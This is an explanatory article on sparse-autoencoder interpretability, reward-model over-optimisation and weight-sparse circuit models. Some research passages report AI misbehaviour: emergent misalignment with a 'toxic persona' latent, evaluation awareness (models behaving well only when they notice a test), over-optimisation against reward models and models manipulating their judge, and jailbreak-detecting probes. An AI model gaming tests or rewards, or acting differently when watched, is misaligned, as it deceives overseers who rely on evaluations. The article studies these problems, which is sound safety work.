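Ben Wang more clearly took this skill from EleutherAI to a lab. He had written the software behind GPT-J, and one of its speed-ups was reused in GPT-NeoX-20B. But he joined OpenAI to do language-model research. Black, the lead developer of GPT-NeoX-20B, took his experience to Conjecture, which built its own software for training and deploying models quickly. The five people credited with GPT-NeoX-20B's training infrastructure include neither of the two alumni known to have joined a frontier lab's safety or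 interpretability team.

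## Sparse autoencoders, from a volunteer project to GPT-4 and Claude

The two alumni who joined a lab's safety or interpretability team, Hoagy Cunningham and Leo Gao, both worked on sparse autoencoders. In 2024 their labs believed the method might eventually give them a readable list of everything a model represents. By 2025 researchers at several labs doubted this, and some had moved on to other methods.

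### Encoder, decoder and penalty

Researchers train an SAE without labels for the concepts they hope to find, and check afterwards which text sets off each latent.

Cunningham and colleagues used a simple version. Let $x$ be the list of activations for one token. The encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix $M$ with one row per latent, adds a number $b$ to each result, and replaces anything negative with zero (an operation called ReLU):

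$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b)$$

The entries of $c$ are the strengths of the latents. The decoder multiplies each latent's row of $M$, written $f_i$, by the latent's strength and adds up the results:

$$\hat{x} = M^{T}c = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

A row of $M$ is therefore both the pattern that sets off a latent and the pattern that the latent adds to the reconstruction.

$b$ removes interference between features, as the pentagon in "Toy Models of Superposition" illustrates. The pentagon represents five features as directions in two dimensions. Suppose these directions are the rows of $M$ and one feature is on at strength 1. Multiplying by $M$ gives 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. If every entry of $b$ is −0.31, only the right latent stays active, though its strength is 0.69 instead of 1.

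Training adjusts $M$ and $b$ to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the L1 penalty, a constant $\alpha$ times the sum of the strengths. Without the penalty, an SAE with more latents than activations could use nearly all its latents on every token and rebuild the activations perfectly without separating any concepts. A larger $\alpha$ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction worse.

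The L1 penalty is used instead of a more natural penalty on the number of active latents. That number stays the same when a strength changes slightly, so it can't show which way to adjust the strength during training, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research. The L1 penalty can, but doubling the length of every row of $M$ and halving every strength would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of each row at 1.

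### The Pythia experiments

Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. It has 512 entries per token in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M. They trained each SAE on 5 to 50 million of these lists, which took under an hour on one of the GPUs that CoreWeave supplied through EleutherAI.

They judged whether the latents made sense with a scoring method from the OpenAI paper on explaining neurons, which Gao had co-written. GPT-4 read five passages that strongly activated a latent and described what it responded to. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's activations on ten other passages, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so a perfect description scores 1 and a useless one about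 0. Among the first five latents in one layer, the best score was 0.57, for a latent that responded to the number 5 and more weakly to some names. The worst was −0.11, for a latent described as "actions performed by a subject or object".

Cunningham and colleagues compared the SAE with several other ways of dividing up the same activations. One used the individual entries of the residual stream, the equivalent of looking at single neurons. Another was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. A third, independent component analysis (ICA), looks for directions whose values are statistically independent of each other. The team scored 150 features from each method and also tried random directions.

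SAE latents were far easier to explain than the alternatives in the early layers, but by layer 4 ICA did about as well, and in the final layer the SAE was barely better. SAEs may work less well in later layers. The scoring method may also explain the decline, because late features are often best described by their effect on the model's next word, and GPT-4 saw only the text that activated them.

A high score shows that a latent is easy to describe, but the model might not use it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore tested whether latents affected the model's predictions. They gave Pythia-410M sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They also ran a version with Vanessa in place of Bob and recorded the strengths of the latents. Then they reran the original sentence with a few latents set to their strengths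 in the Vanessa version, and measured how close the model's predictions came to its predictions for that version.

This took fewer and smaller changes with SAE latents than with PCA components. An SAE trained without the L1 penalty did not have this advantage, so sparsity was probably responsible. The evidence comes from one simple task, and an algorithm chose which latents to change by testing them on 50 example sentences.

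Some latents were easy to interpret. One responded almost entirely to apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict the "s" that follows in words like "let's". Another, in the last layer, responded inside brackets and made a closing bracket more likely. Cunningham and colleagues traced it back through the earlier layers to latents for things that often come before a closing bracket, such as dates and acronyms.

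The reconstructions still lost a lot of information. When the researchers replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's version, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 40 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 40 equally likely tokens. The SAEs also did badly on the activations of the model's neurons, where many latents never activated.

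The researchers hoped the method would contribute to "enumerative safety", a plan to list all of a model's features and so guarantee that it will not do something dangerous, such as deceive its users. One of their results was evidence against there being a single correct list. As they varied $\alpha$, the SAE's accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, with no point that clearly marked the right number of features to split the activations into.

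### Why OpenAI dropped the L1 penalty

OpenAI's team had two problems with the standard SAE design. The L1 penalty made the latents' activations too low, and in larger SAEs, many latents stopped activating.

The penalty lowers strengths because it grows with the strength of every latent, including those that should be active. Suppose that only one latent is active, its direction is exactly right and its true strength is $a$. If the autoencoder gives it strength $c$, the loss is $(a - c)^2 + \alpha c$, which is smallest at $c = a - \alpha/2$. With $a = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the correct strength of 1 gives a loss of 0.2, while a strength of 0.9 gives 0.19, so training lowers the strength to 0.9.

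Gao and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with TopK, which keeps only the $k$ strongest latents for each token, so the loss is just the reconstruction error. Researchers can set the number of active latents directly instead of tuning $\alpha$ to reach it. With 32,768 latents, TopK reconstructed better than the L1 design at the same sparsity, and the improvement was larger for larger SAEs.

To check how much of the gap came from the strengths, they took trained SAEs, kept the same latents active for each token, and adjusted only the strengths to get the best reconstruction. The strengths tended to rise in the L1 SAEs, as the argument above predicts, but not in the TopK SAEs. This adjustment closed only part of the gap, so TopK must also have chosen better latents or learned better directions.

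TopK uses exactly $k$ latents for every token, whether the token is a comma or the key word in a legal argument. Gao and colleagues thought this was probably not ideal. Later designs such as Batch TopK instead fix the total number of active latents across many tokens, so some tokens can use more than others.

Dead latents are hard to revive because a latent that is never among the $k$ strongest contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so training has no error from which to correct it. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not activated in 10 million tokens. When they took no precautions, up to 90 percent of the latents died in their tests on GPT-2 Small.

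They found two remedies. One was to initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent starts out detecting the same pattern it adds back. Cunningham and colleagues had used a single matrix for both, so the two always matched. OpenAI used separate matrices, which could diverge during training.

The other remedy was an auxiliary loss. The team took the dead latents that came closest to activating, typically 512 of them, and trained them to rebuild the error left over after the live latents had rebuilt the activations. This gave the dead latents something to learn from and added only about 10 percent to the computation. In the SAE that the team trained on GPT-4, 7 percent of the latents were dead. That figure and the 90 percent come from different models, so comparing them doesn't show how much the remedies helped on GPT-4.

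### Sixteen million latents

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained their largest SAE, for GPT-4, on at least 800 times as much data as Cunningham and colleagues used. The OpenAI team took activations from five-sixths of the way through the model, where they expected to find many concepts not yet specialised for predicting the next word.

They trained a series of smaller SAEs on GPT-4 to see how the reconstruction error depends on the number of latents, $n$, and the number active per token, $k$. They normalised the error so that 1 is the score for always guessing the average activation, and 0 is a perfect reconstruction. The formula they fitted was:

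$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

The second term does not contain $n$, so it is a floor that no number of latents can get below. With $k = 32$, the formula simplifies to roughly

$$L \approx 0.20 + 1.49\,n^{-0.163}$$

| Latents ($k = 32$) | Error above the floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 16.8 million | 0.10 | 0.30 |
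| 1.07 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Increasing the number of latents 128-fold, from 131,072 to 16.8 million, lowers the error from 0.42 to 0.30. Another 64-fold increase would lower it only to 0.25. The last two rows are values from the formula, not measurements. The last row describes an SAE far larger than any the team trained. The middle row describes one trained until it stops improving, and OpenAI did not have enough computing power to do that at 16 million latents.

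Gao and colleagues had not expected the floor. They suggested that some activations may be noise, or may have a structure that a sum of a few directions cannot capture. In either case, a bigger SAE would not produce a complete list of GPT-4's features. Allowing more active latents per token lowers the floor only a little (the formula gives about 0.18 for $k = 128$) and leaves researchers with more to read.

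To find out how much of GPT-4's ability is lost at an error of 0.30, the team ran GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activations and measured how well it predicted text. The SAE recovered 98.2 percent of the performance on the usual measure, which compares the result with setting all the activations to zero. Gao and colleagues considered this measure misleading, because zeroing the activations does so much damage that even a poor SAE scores well.

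They asked instead how much computing power it would take to train an ordinary language model that predicted text as well as the altered model, and found that it was 10 percent of what OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-4. The drop in quality was much less than tenfold. With an illustrative scaling exponent of 0.07, cutting the compute to a tenth raises the part of the prediction loss above its floor by about 17 percent. The gap is still large for safety research, because the part that the SAE missed could include a capability that GPT-4 has and a much smaller model lacks.

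That test, which the paper calls downstream loss, was one of four measures of quality. The other three tested whether the latents meant anything, and the team ran them mostly on GPT-2 Small. For one of these, probe loss, the team collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks and looked for the single latent that did each one best. An SAE that had found a concept such as positive sentiment should have one latent that tracks it. Larger SAEs generally did better. But researchers have to decide in advance which concepts a good SAE should contain, and the team admitted that the measure was noisy.

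To measure explainability, the team checked whether simple word patterns could predict when a latent would activate. It was wary of the scoring method that Cunningham and colleagues had used, because it can reward descriptions that are too broad. One latent activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description that covered every use of "stop" still scored well. This leniency can raise the scores of any method of dividing up the activations, so it casts more doubt on Cunningham's absolute scores than on the SAE's lead over PCA.

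The last measure was the sparsity of ablation effects. The team removed one latent at a time and measured how widely the model's predictions changed. Removing an SAE latent affected the equivalent of 10 to 14 percent of the possible predictions, compared with about 60 percent for one entry of the residual stream. These narrower effects make latents more useful for explaining behaviour.

Larger SAEs generally did better on all four measures. The best number of active latents was less clear, because increasing it improved the probe and ablation results, but word patterns then explained the latents less well. These trends no longer held at 512 active latents, which is close to the 768 entries of GPT-2 Small's residual stream.

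In GPT-4, the team found latents for complex ideas, including some that responded to one concept in several languages. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) gives the example of a latent for human imperfection, which responds to sentences like "My Dad wasn't perfect". But when Gao and colleagues looked at random activations and not just the strongest ones, they found that many GPT-4 latents did not have one clear meaning.

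### Thirty-four million features in Claude

Anthropic had published its own work on large SAEs a few weeks earlier, in May 2024. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), which Cunningham co-authored, describes three SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic's customers were then using. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and were trained on activations from the middle of the model, where the team expected to find abstract concepts.

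Anthropic kept the L1 penalty, but multiplied each latent's strength by the length of its decoder direction before summing. This prevented the SAEs from lowering the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions, without holding the lengths constant. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the SAEs explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

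Dead latents were a bigger problem. About 2 percent were dead in the smallest SAE, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest, which left about 12 million of the largest SAE's 34 million latents alive. OpenAI's SAE had half as many latents in total, but about 15.6 million were alive by the same definition. OpenAI's own L1 SAEs on GPT-2 Small had few dead latents when the team restarted the dead ones during training, so the L1 penalty wasn't necessarily the cause.

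One of Anthropic's features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the SAE was trained only on text. Another, for transport infrastructure, responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. Others responded to sarcasm, errors in code, sycophancy and deception. Strengthening or weakening a feature changed Claude's behaviour in ways that fitted the feature's description, so the features did more than correlate with the text.

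Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into the deception feature, since a model that has read about lies can represent lying without ever lying itself. They also found that the SAE had to be larger to have separate features for rarer concepts, so a complete list would take a lot of compute. They had no rigorous way to tell whether the features faithfully captured Claude's computations.

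### Did SAEs do anything that simpler tools could not?

Much of the evidence for SAEs up to this point came from people looking at features and finding that they made sense. In 2025 several groups ran a more demanding test, comparing SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks. Usually the simpler method was a linear probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations with labelled examples.

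Kantamneni and Engels (2025) tested probes built from SAE latents in conditions where SAEs should help: very little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data that differed from the training data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reported that SAE probes sometimes won on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. SAEs also seemed good at finding faults in datasets, but simple alternatives did about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers called the results "substantially more negative" than their earlier ones.

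Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained probes to detect when a user intends harm, a task that matters for safety. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that they had trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, and tested them on 3,850 prompts of a different kind. The test prompts included jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's safeguards) that were not in the training data, and harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request to put a harmful text into capital letters.

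Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A single SAE latent could not fit the training data. About 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new prompts. The team had expected SAEs to do better because a linear probe can use any pattern in the activations, including accidental ones, while a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should depend on the concept itself.

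Additional training on conversations closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests the SAE had lost some of the information about harmful intent. The SAE latents did help the team notice accidental differences between its harmful and harmless prompts, such as endings in brackets. Smith and colleagues stopped prioritizing basic SAE research but kept SAEs as a tool.

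Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thought they had drawn the wrong lesson from the probing experiment. He argued that even a perfect SAE, with nothing missing and every latent understandable, might not beat a linear probe at classification. He thought the experiment tested a different claim, that classifiers work better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. He saw more promise in using SAEs to find and remove an unwanted influence when there is no labelled data to isolate it.

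Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that the probing result was only one of his reasons. Several other attempts to use SAEs had failed, and the successes seemed niche. He also thought the size of the gap mattered, because an SAE that had found the right concepts should at least have come close. Marks's objection weakens the case that SAEs find the wrong features, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to monitor prompts with them, because a linear probe needs less compute and works better.

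Marks agreed that some of SAEs' successes now looked less impressive. One was Anthropic's auditing game, in which researchers look for a problem that colleagues have deliberately put into a model. SAEs had seemed unusually good at this, but searching the training data by meaning also worked well. He had also used SAE features to remove the influence of gender from a classifier that predicts people's occupations, but deleting gendered words from the text worked well too.

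### Investigating models at OpenAI and Anthropic

SAEs have done better when researchers did not know in advance what they were looking for. In June 2025, OpenAI published a study of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers about unrelated subjects. Tom Dupré la Tour, a core contributor to the GPT-4 SAE, worked on the study.

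They compared the strength of an SAE's latents before and after this kind of training. Some of the latents that grew stronger corresponded to unpleasant characters in the training text, including one the team called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this latent in the original model produced harmful answers, and weakening it in the retrained model reduced them. A linear probe needs labelled examples of a concept, so researchers could not have used one to find this explanation without already having thought of it.

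Anthropic has used SAE features in a similar way to audit its own models before release. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gave as an influential example Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to notice when someone is testing it. If a model behaves well only because it has noticed the test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave with real users. Anthropic's researchers found that some of the SAE features that grew stronger during the model's training were for fake or suspicious content.

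### The method in late 2026

SAEs are still common in interpretability research, but researchers now use the L1 design that Cunningham and colleagues used mainly as a baseline for newer ones, Barez and colleagues report in a survey. They recommend TopK when computing power is limited. Designs that learn a separate threshold for each latent can reconstruct activations better but take more tuning, and better reconstruction does not reliably make an SAE more useful. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI was one of the survey's senior advisers.

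They also describe faults that remain in newer designs. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific latent activates instead. For example, a latent for words that start with S may miss "short" because "short" has its own latent. Relying on the general latent would then lead to the wrong conclusion that the model had not represented the letter. Training on the same data from a different random starting point can also give substantially different features. This is a serious problem for enumerative safety, which assumes that there is one list of features to find.

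In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the latents with the largest share of total activation were less interpretable and more redundant. The ten most frequently active latents typically account for about 8 percent of the activation on an input, and for more than 30 percent in some SAEs. An average interpretability score that counts every latent equally therefore makes an SAE look easier to understand than it is.

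Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies to find out why they disagree about how useful SAEs are. One reason is that researchers compare SAEs with baselines of different strength. A feature can also be easy to describe without being part of the model's computation, or useful for steering a model without explaining it. They mention tests in which SAEs trained on models with random weights got interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. Such scores, including those in the Pythia experiments, are therefore weak evidence unless researchers also test what a feature does, as Cunningham and colleagues did with the names.

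Nanda, Smith and their colleagues at Google DeepMind went further in December 2025, writing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had turned away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now chose problems by their importance for safety.

Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Jack Lindsey, an author of the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, described it in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by using SAEs to break them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now wants to catch misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words and to explain incidents in which Claude has misbehaved.

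One of the team's newer tools, the Jacobian lens, also reads out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. Researchers compute it by averaging how small changes in a layer's activations affect what comes later in the model, without first training millions of latents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version in *Circuits Updates* in October 2026.

OpenAI has published no comparable statement, but by late 2025 Gao had moved from interpreting already trained models with SAEs to training weight-sparse models, whose internals are less entangled.

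## Research taste: scaling laws, strong baselines and fully explained circuits

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind were explaining why they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models, while Leo Gao was training models simple enough to explain completely. The skills he had used on sparse autoencoders would have suited either approach, so his choice reflects the kind of judgement researchers call taste.

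### Taste, skill and agenda

The *Research Taste* entry on LessWrong, a forum that many alignment researchers use, defines taste as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. *TastyBench*, an attempt to measure taste in language models, leaves out engineering skill. Taste here means a researcher's judgement of which questions are worth asking and what evidence is enough to answer them. It is separate from skill, which is what a researcher can do, and from an agenda, which is what an employer assigns. For example, someone might be able to train an SAE on GPT-4, think it a waste of time, and do it anyway because the team has decided to.

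A published paper mixes all three, and outsiders rarely learn who chose the question. A preference that recurs across projects with different subjects and colleagues is one clue. Gao's over-optimisation paper of 2022 and his weight-sparse paper of 2025 share no author except Gao. All of this evidence concerns one person, so it cannot show whether EleutherAI's alumni share a taste.

It also can't easily show whether his taste is good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten safety researchers to score research proposals written by a Claude model. When two researchers compared the same proposals, they preferred the same one 53 percent of the time, which is close to chance. Discussing the proposals in pairs did not raise agreement overall (49 percent), though agreement reached 68 percent on the judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about. The ten had six months to four years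 of experience, so senior researchers might agree more often.

### Gao's rules for research

In a public forum post, Gao listed lessons from machine-learning research. He thinks a surprising result in your own experiment is 80 percent likely to be a bug, so you should look for bugs before a theory. He thinks most techniques look good only because researchers compared them with a weak baseline, the simpler method that a new one has to beat. He also believes that most well-executed research is useless because it went in the wrong direction. In his view, the best way to work is to satisfy your curiosity and think about the paper later.

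These rules describe what Gao values, and he may not always follow them. He does not say where he learned them. Several readers, including one who had done research in finance, replied that they had found the same things, so the rules are too common to show that he learned them at EleutherAI. The group did give its members reasons to adopt them. It had announced scores for GPT-NeoX-20B that were disappointing partly because of a bug in its own code for merging the model.

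### Optimising against an imperfect judge

Gao's first big project at OpenAI appeared in October 2022, within about six months of his arrival. It was about reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. The developers then adjust the language model to get high scores from the reward model.

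The reward model only approximates what people want, so a language model optimised hard enough against it will eventually produce answers that score highly but that people don't like. Researchers had often seen this over-optimisation but had not measured it carefully, because doing so required new human judgements at every stage of training.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by replacing the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They could then optimise a language model against a proxy and use the gold model to check, at almost no cost, whether the answers had really improved.

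They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model's weights so that it writes high-scoring answers. For both, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the results had moved from the original model. It is zero when the new model gives every answer the same probability as the old one, and it grows as the new model favours answers that the old one rarely gave. For best-of-$n$, it is exactly $\log n - (n-1)/n$, using the natural logarithm.

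With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation then lowers it.

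Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ in the best-of-$n$ formula. These values are invented, but they give a curve of the right shape. The original model scores 0 on average, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation better.

| Answers to choose from ($n$) | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
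| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is always at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, which is 2 here and corresponds to choosing from about 147 answers. Choosing from 60,000 takes about 400 times as much work as choosing from 147 and gives a worse answer than choosing from ten. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and then falls more gently, because $\log d$ grows more slowly than $d$.

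Results for single questions are messier. One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy picked "A sponge" from ten answers. It picked an answer about a tornado from 100, which the gold model rated much lower, and a pothole from 30,000. The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, a reminder that its scores are also only a model's estimates of the truth.

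The evidence in this paper fits Gao's rules fairly well. He and his co-authors chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and only then ran the experiment up to 60,000, so the new data could have contradicted it. They also found that proxies learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. To check whether those proxies had simply trained for too few steps, they trained some for four passes over the same data. The gold score did not change, whereas four times as much new data improved it substantially. They acknowledged that the reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at zero and so must be wrong there, but kept it because the alternatives predicted worse or needed an extra constant.

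They explained the shape of the curves with two kinds of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. The first comes from noise. If a proxy's score is the gold score plus random error of equal variance, then on average only half of any gain in the proxy score is real. Noise alone could never make the gold score fall, so they attributed the fall to the second kind, which comes from answers unlike any the proxy had trained on. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

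They did not expect their models to be capable of a third kind, in which the language model deliberately manipulates its judge, and warned that the formulas might no longer hold once models could do this. Using a gold model also leaves out a problem that any real system has, which is that people's ratings are an imperfect guide to what they want.

### The formulas since 2022

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the formula for reinforcement learning also describes methods that train the language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's verdicts standing in for the gold score, the formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the form Gao's team had used for best-of-$n$, fit about as well as the formula, so the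 data are not evidence that the logarithmic form is the right one.

The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (July 2025) described over-optimisation as the best-known challenge in reward modelling. A common remedy is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) addresses the problem by applying pessimism about uncertain rewards to best-of-$n$ sampling.

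In a summary of their paper, Gao and his co-authors suspected deeper theoretical reasons for the formulas. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supplied part of the theory in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $n$ answers is about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$ above average when $n$ is large. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ is close to $\log n$, so the gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence. Aouad and colleagues proved that in this simplified setting no method of choosing answers can gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence.

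They also found a second ceiling, which depends on how much preference data the reward model was trained on. The model can only guess the score of an answer that appears in no comparison, and $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers. The gain therefore grows only with $\sqrt{\log M}$, however hard anyone optimises. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about a quarter. A developer should therefore let the KL divergence grow with $\log M$ and no further.

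Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found no clean rule for the effect of data, so the law from Aouad and colleagues fills a gap. Aouad and colleagues tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve fitted the peak scores far better than a straight line or a square root. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ did almost as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Their theorem does not explain why the gold score falls. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate from the data, and optimising harder against such an estimate does no harm on average. They have not yet tested the law on human preferences.

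### Models with most of their weights set to zero

Gao's other project started from a different problem, which is that SAEs describe a model's activations in readable terms but leave the computation between one set of activations and the next tangled. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) argued that the field should still aim to understand networks fully, partly because a mechanistic understanding makes it much easier to work out what is really going on. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both Gao and the Google DeepMind team, credits the more pragmatic side with keeping its work tied to actual behaviour and data.

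To make the computation readable, Gao and colleagues trained small language models on Python code and limited each neuron to a few connections, so that it could not spread a concept across hundreds of others. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense model, in which nearly every weight is in use, and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

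They then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they used a process they call pruning, in which an optimiser searches for the smallest set of nodes that can do the task. A node is a single neuron or one of the channels through which a layer reads and writes. The optimiser switches off the other nodes by freezing them at their average activation, so they no longer respond to the input. The remaining nodes had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent.

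A sparse model might have small circuits because it is a worse model, so Gao and colleagues compared it with a dense model that predicted text equally well. They pruned the dense model and found that its circuits were roughly 16 times larger. They also removed the circuit from the sparse model, leaving the rest intact, and performance collapsed.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The model then predicts the matching mark. These components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues thought a researcher might be able to trace the circuit without knowing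 the task in advance.

A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head detects open brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. This is a crude way to count. If each open bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0, a flat list of ten tokens averages 0.1 and a nested one 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. A stray open bracket in a comment before the flat list raises its average to 2 in 11, or 0.18, so the model would probably close two brackets by mistake. A nested list of 100 tokens averages only 0.02, so the model would probably close one bracket instead of two.

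Both tricks worked on the real model, and the long-list trick also fooled dense models of similar ability. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because the researchers used their explanation to predict mistakes they had not yet seen. However, the evidence comes from a circuit they picked partly because it looked simple, and each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand took about a day's work.

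Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They therefore do not expect to build a frontier model this way.

One way around the compute that sparse models need is to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained the two together, with "bridges" that translate each layer's activations from one model to the other. They changed the sparse model's channel that encodes the type of quotation mark, then used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

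Gao and colleagues' announcement gives their longer-term aim as a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked in a comment on it how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons. Gao and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

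### Do the circuits show what the model does?

Jacob Drori, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme, repeated the work in February 2026 on models trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held. On two of the three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and on the third, only some did. Drori then tested whether the circuits were faithful, meaning they do what the original model does.

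In one test, the pruned model had to predict "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's, a nonsense task that the original model had no reason to have learned. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time, compared with about ten nodes for the sensible task of choosing "she" or "he". If pruning can build a circuit for a behaviour the model never had, finding a small circuit is weak evidence that the model works that way.

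Another test used sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", which should continue with "her". Every sentence used for pruning had one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. On sentences like that, the full model gave the right pronoun a probability of 81 percent, but many of the circuits Drori extracted got them almost completely wrong. Some nodes also responded to different things before and after pruning.

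Drori concluded that the pruning method was flawed, but left open whether weight-sparse training was a good idea. The objection also applies less directly to the original circuits than to Drori's, because Drori mostly set the removed nodes to zero, while Gao's team had replaced them with averages. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, and later thought that averages might have been more faithful. Gao's team had written that their own test was imperfect and that a stricter one would eventually be necessary. A researcher working on a related method suggested removing random or deliberately difficult sets of nodes, so that a circuit could not depend on errors that happen to cancel out.

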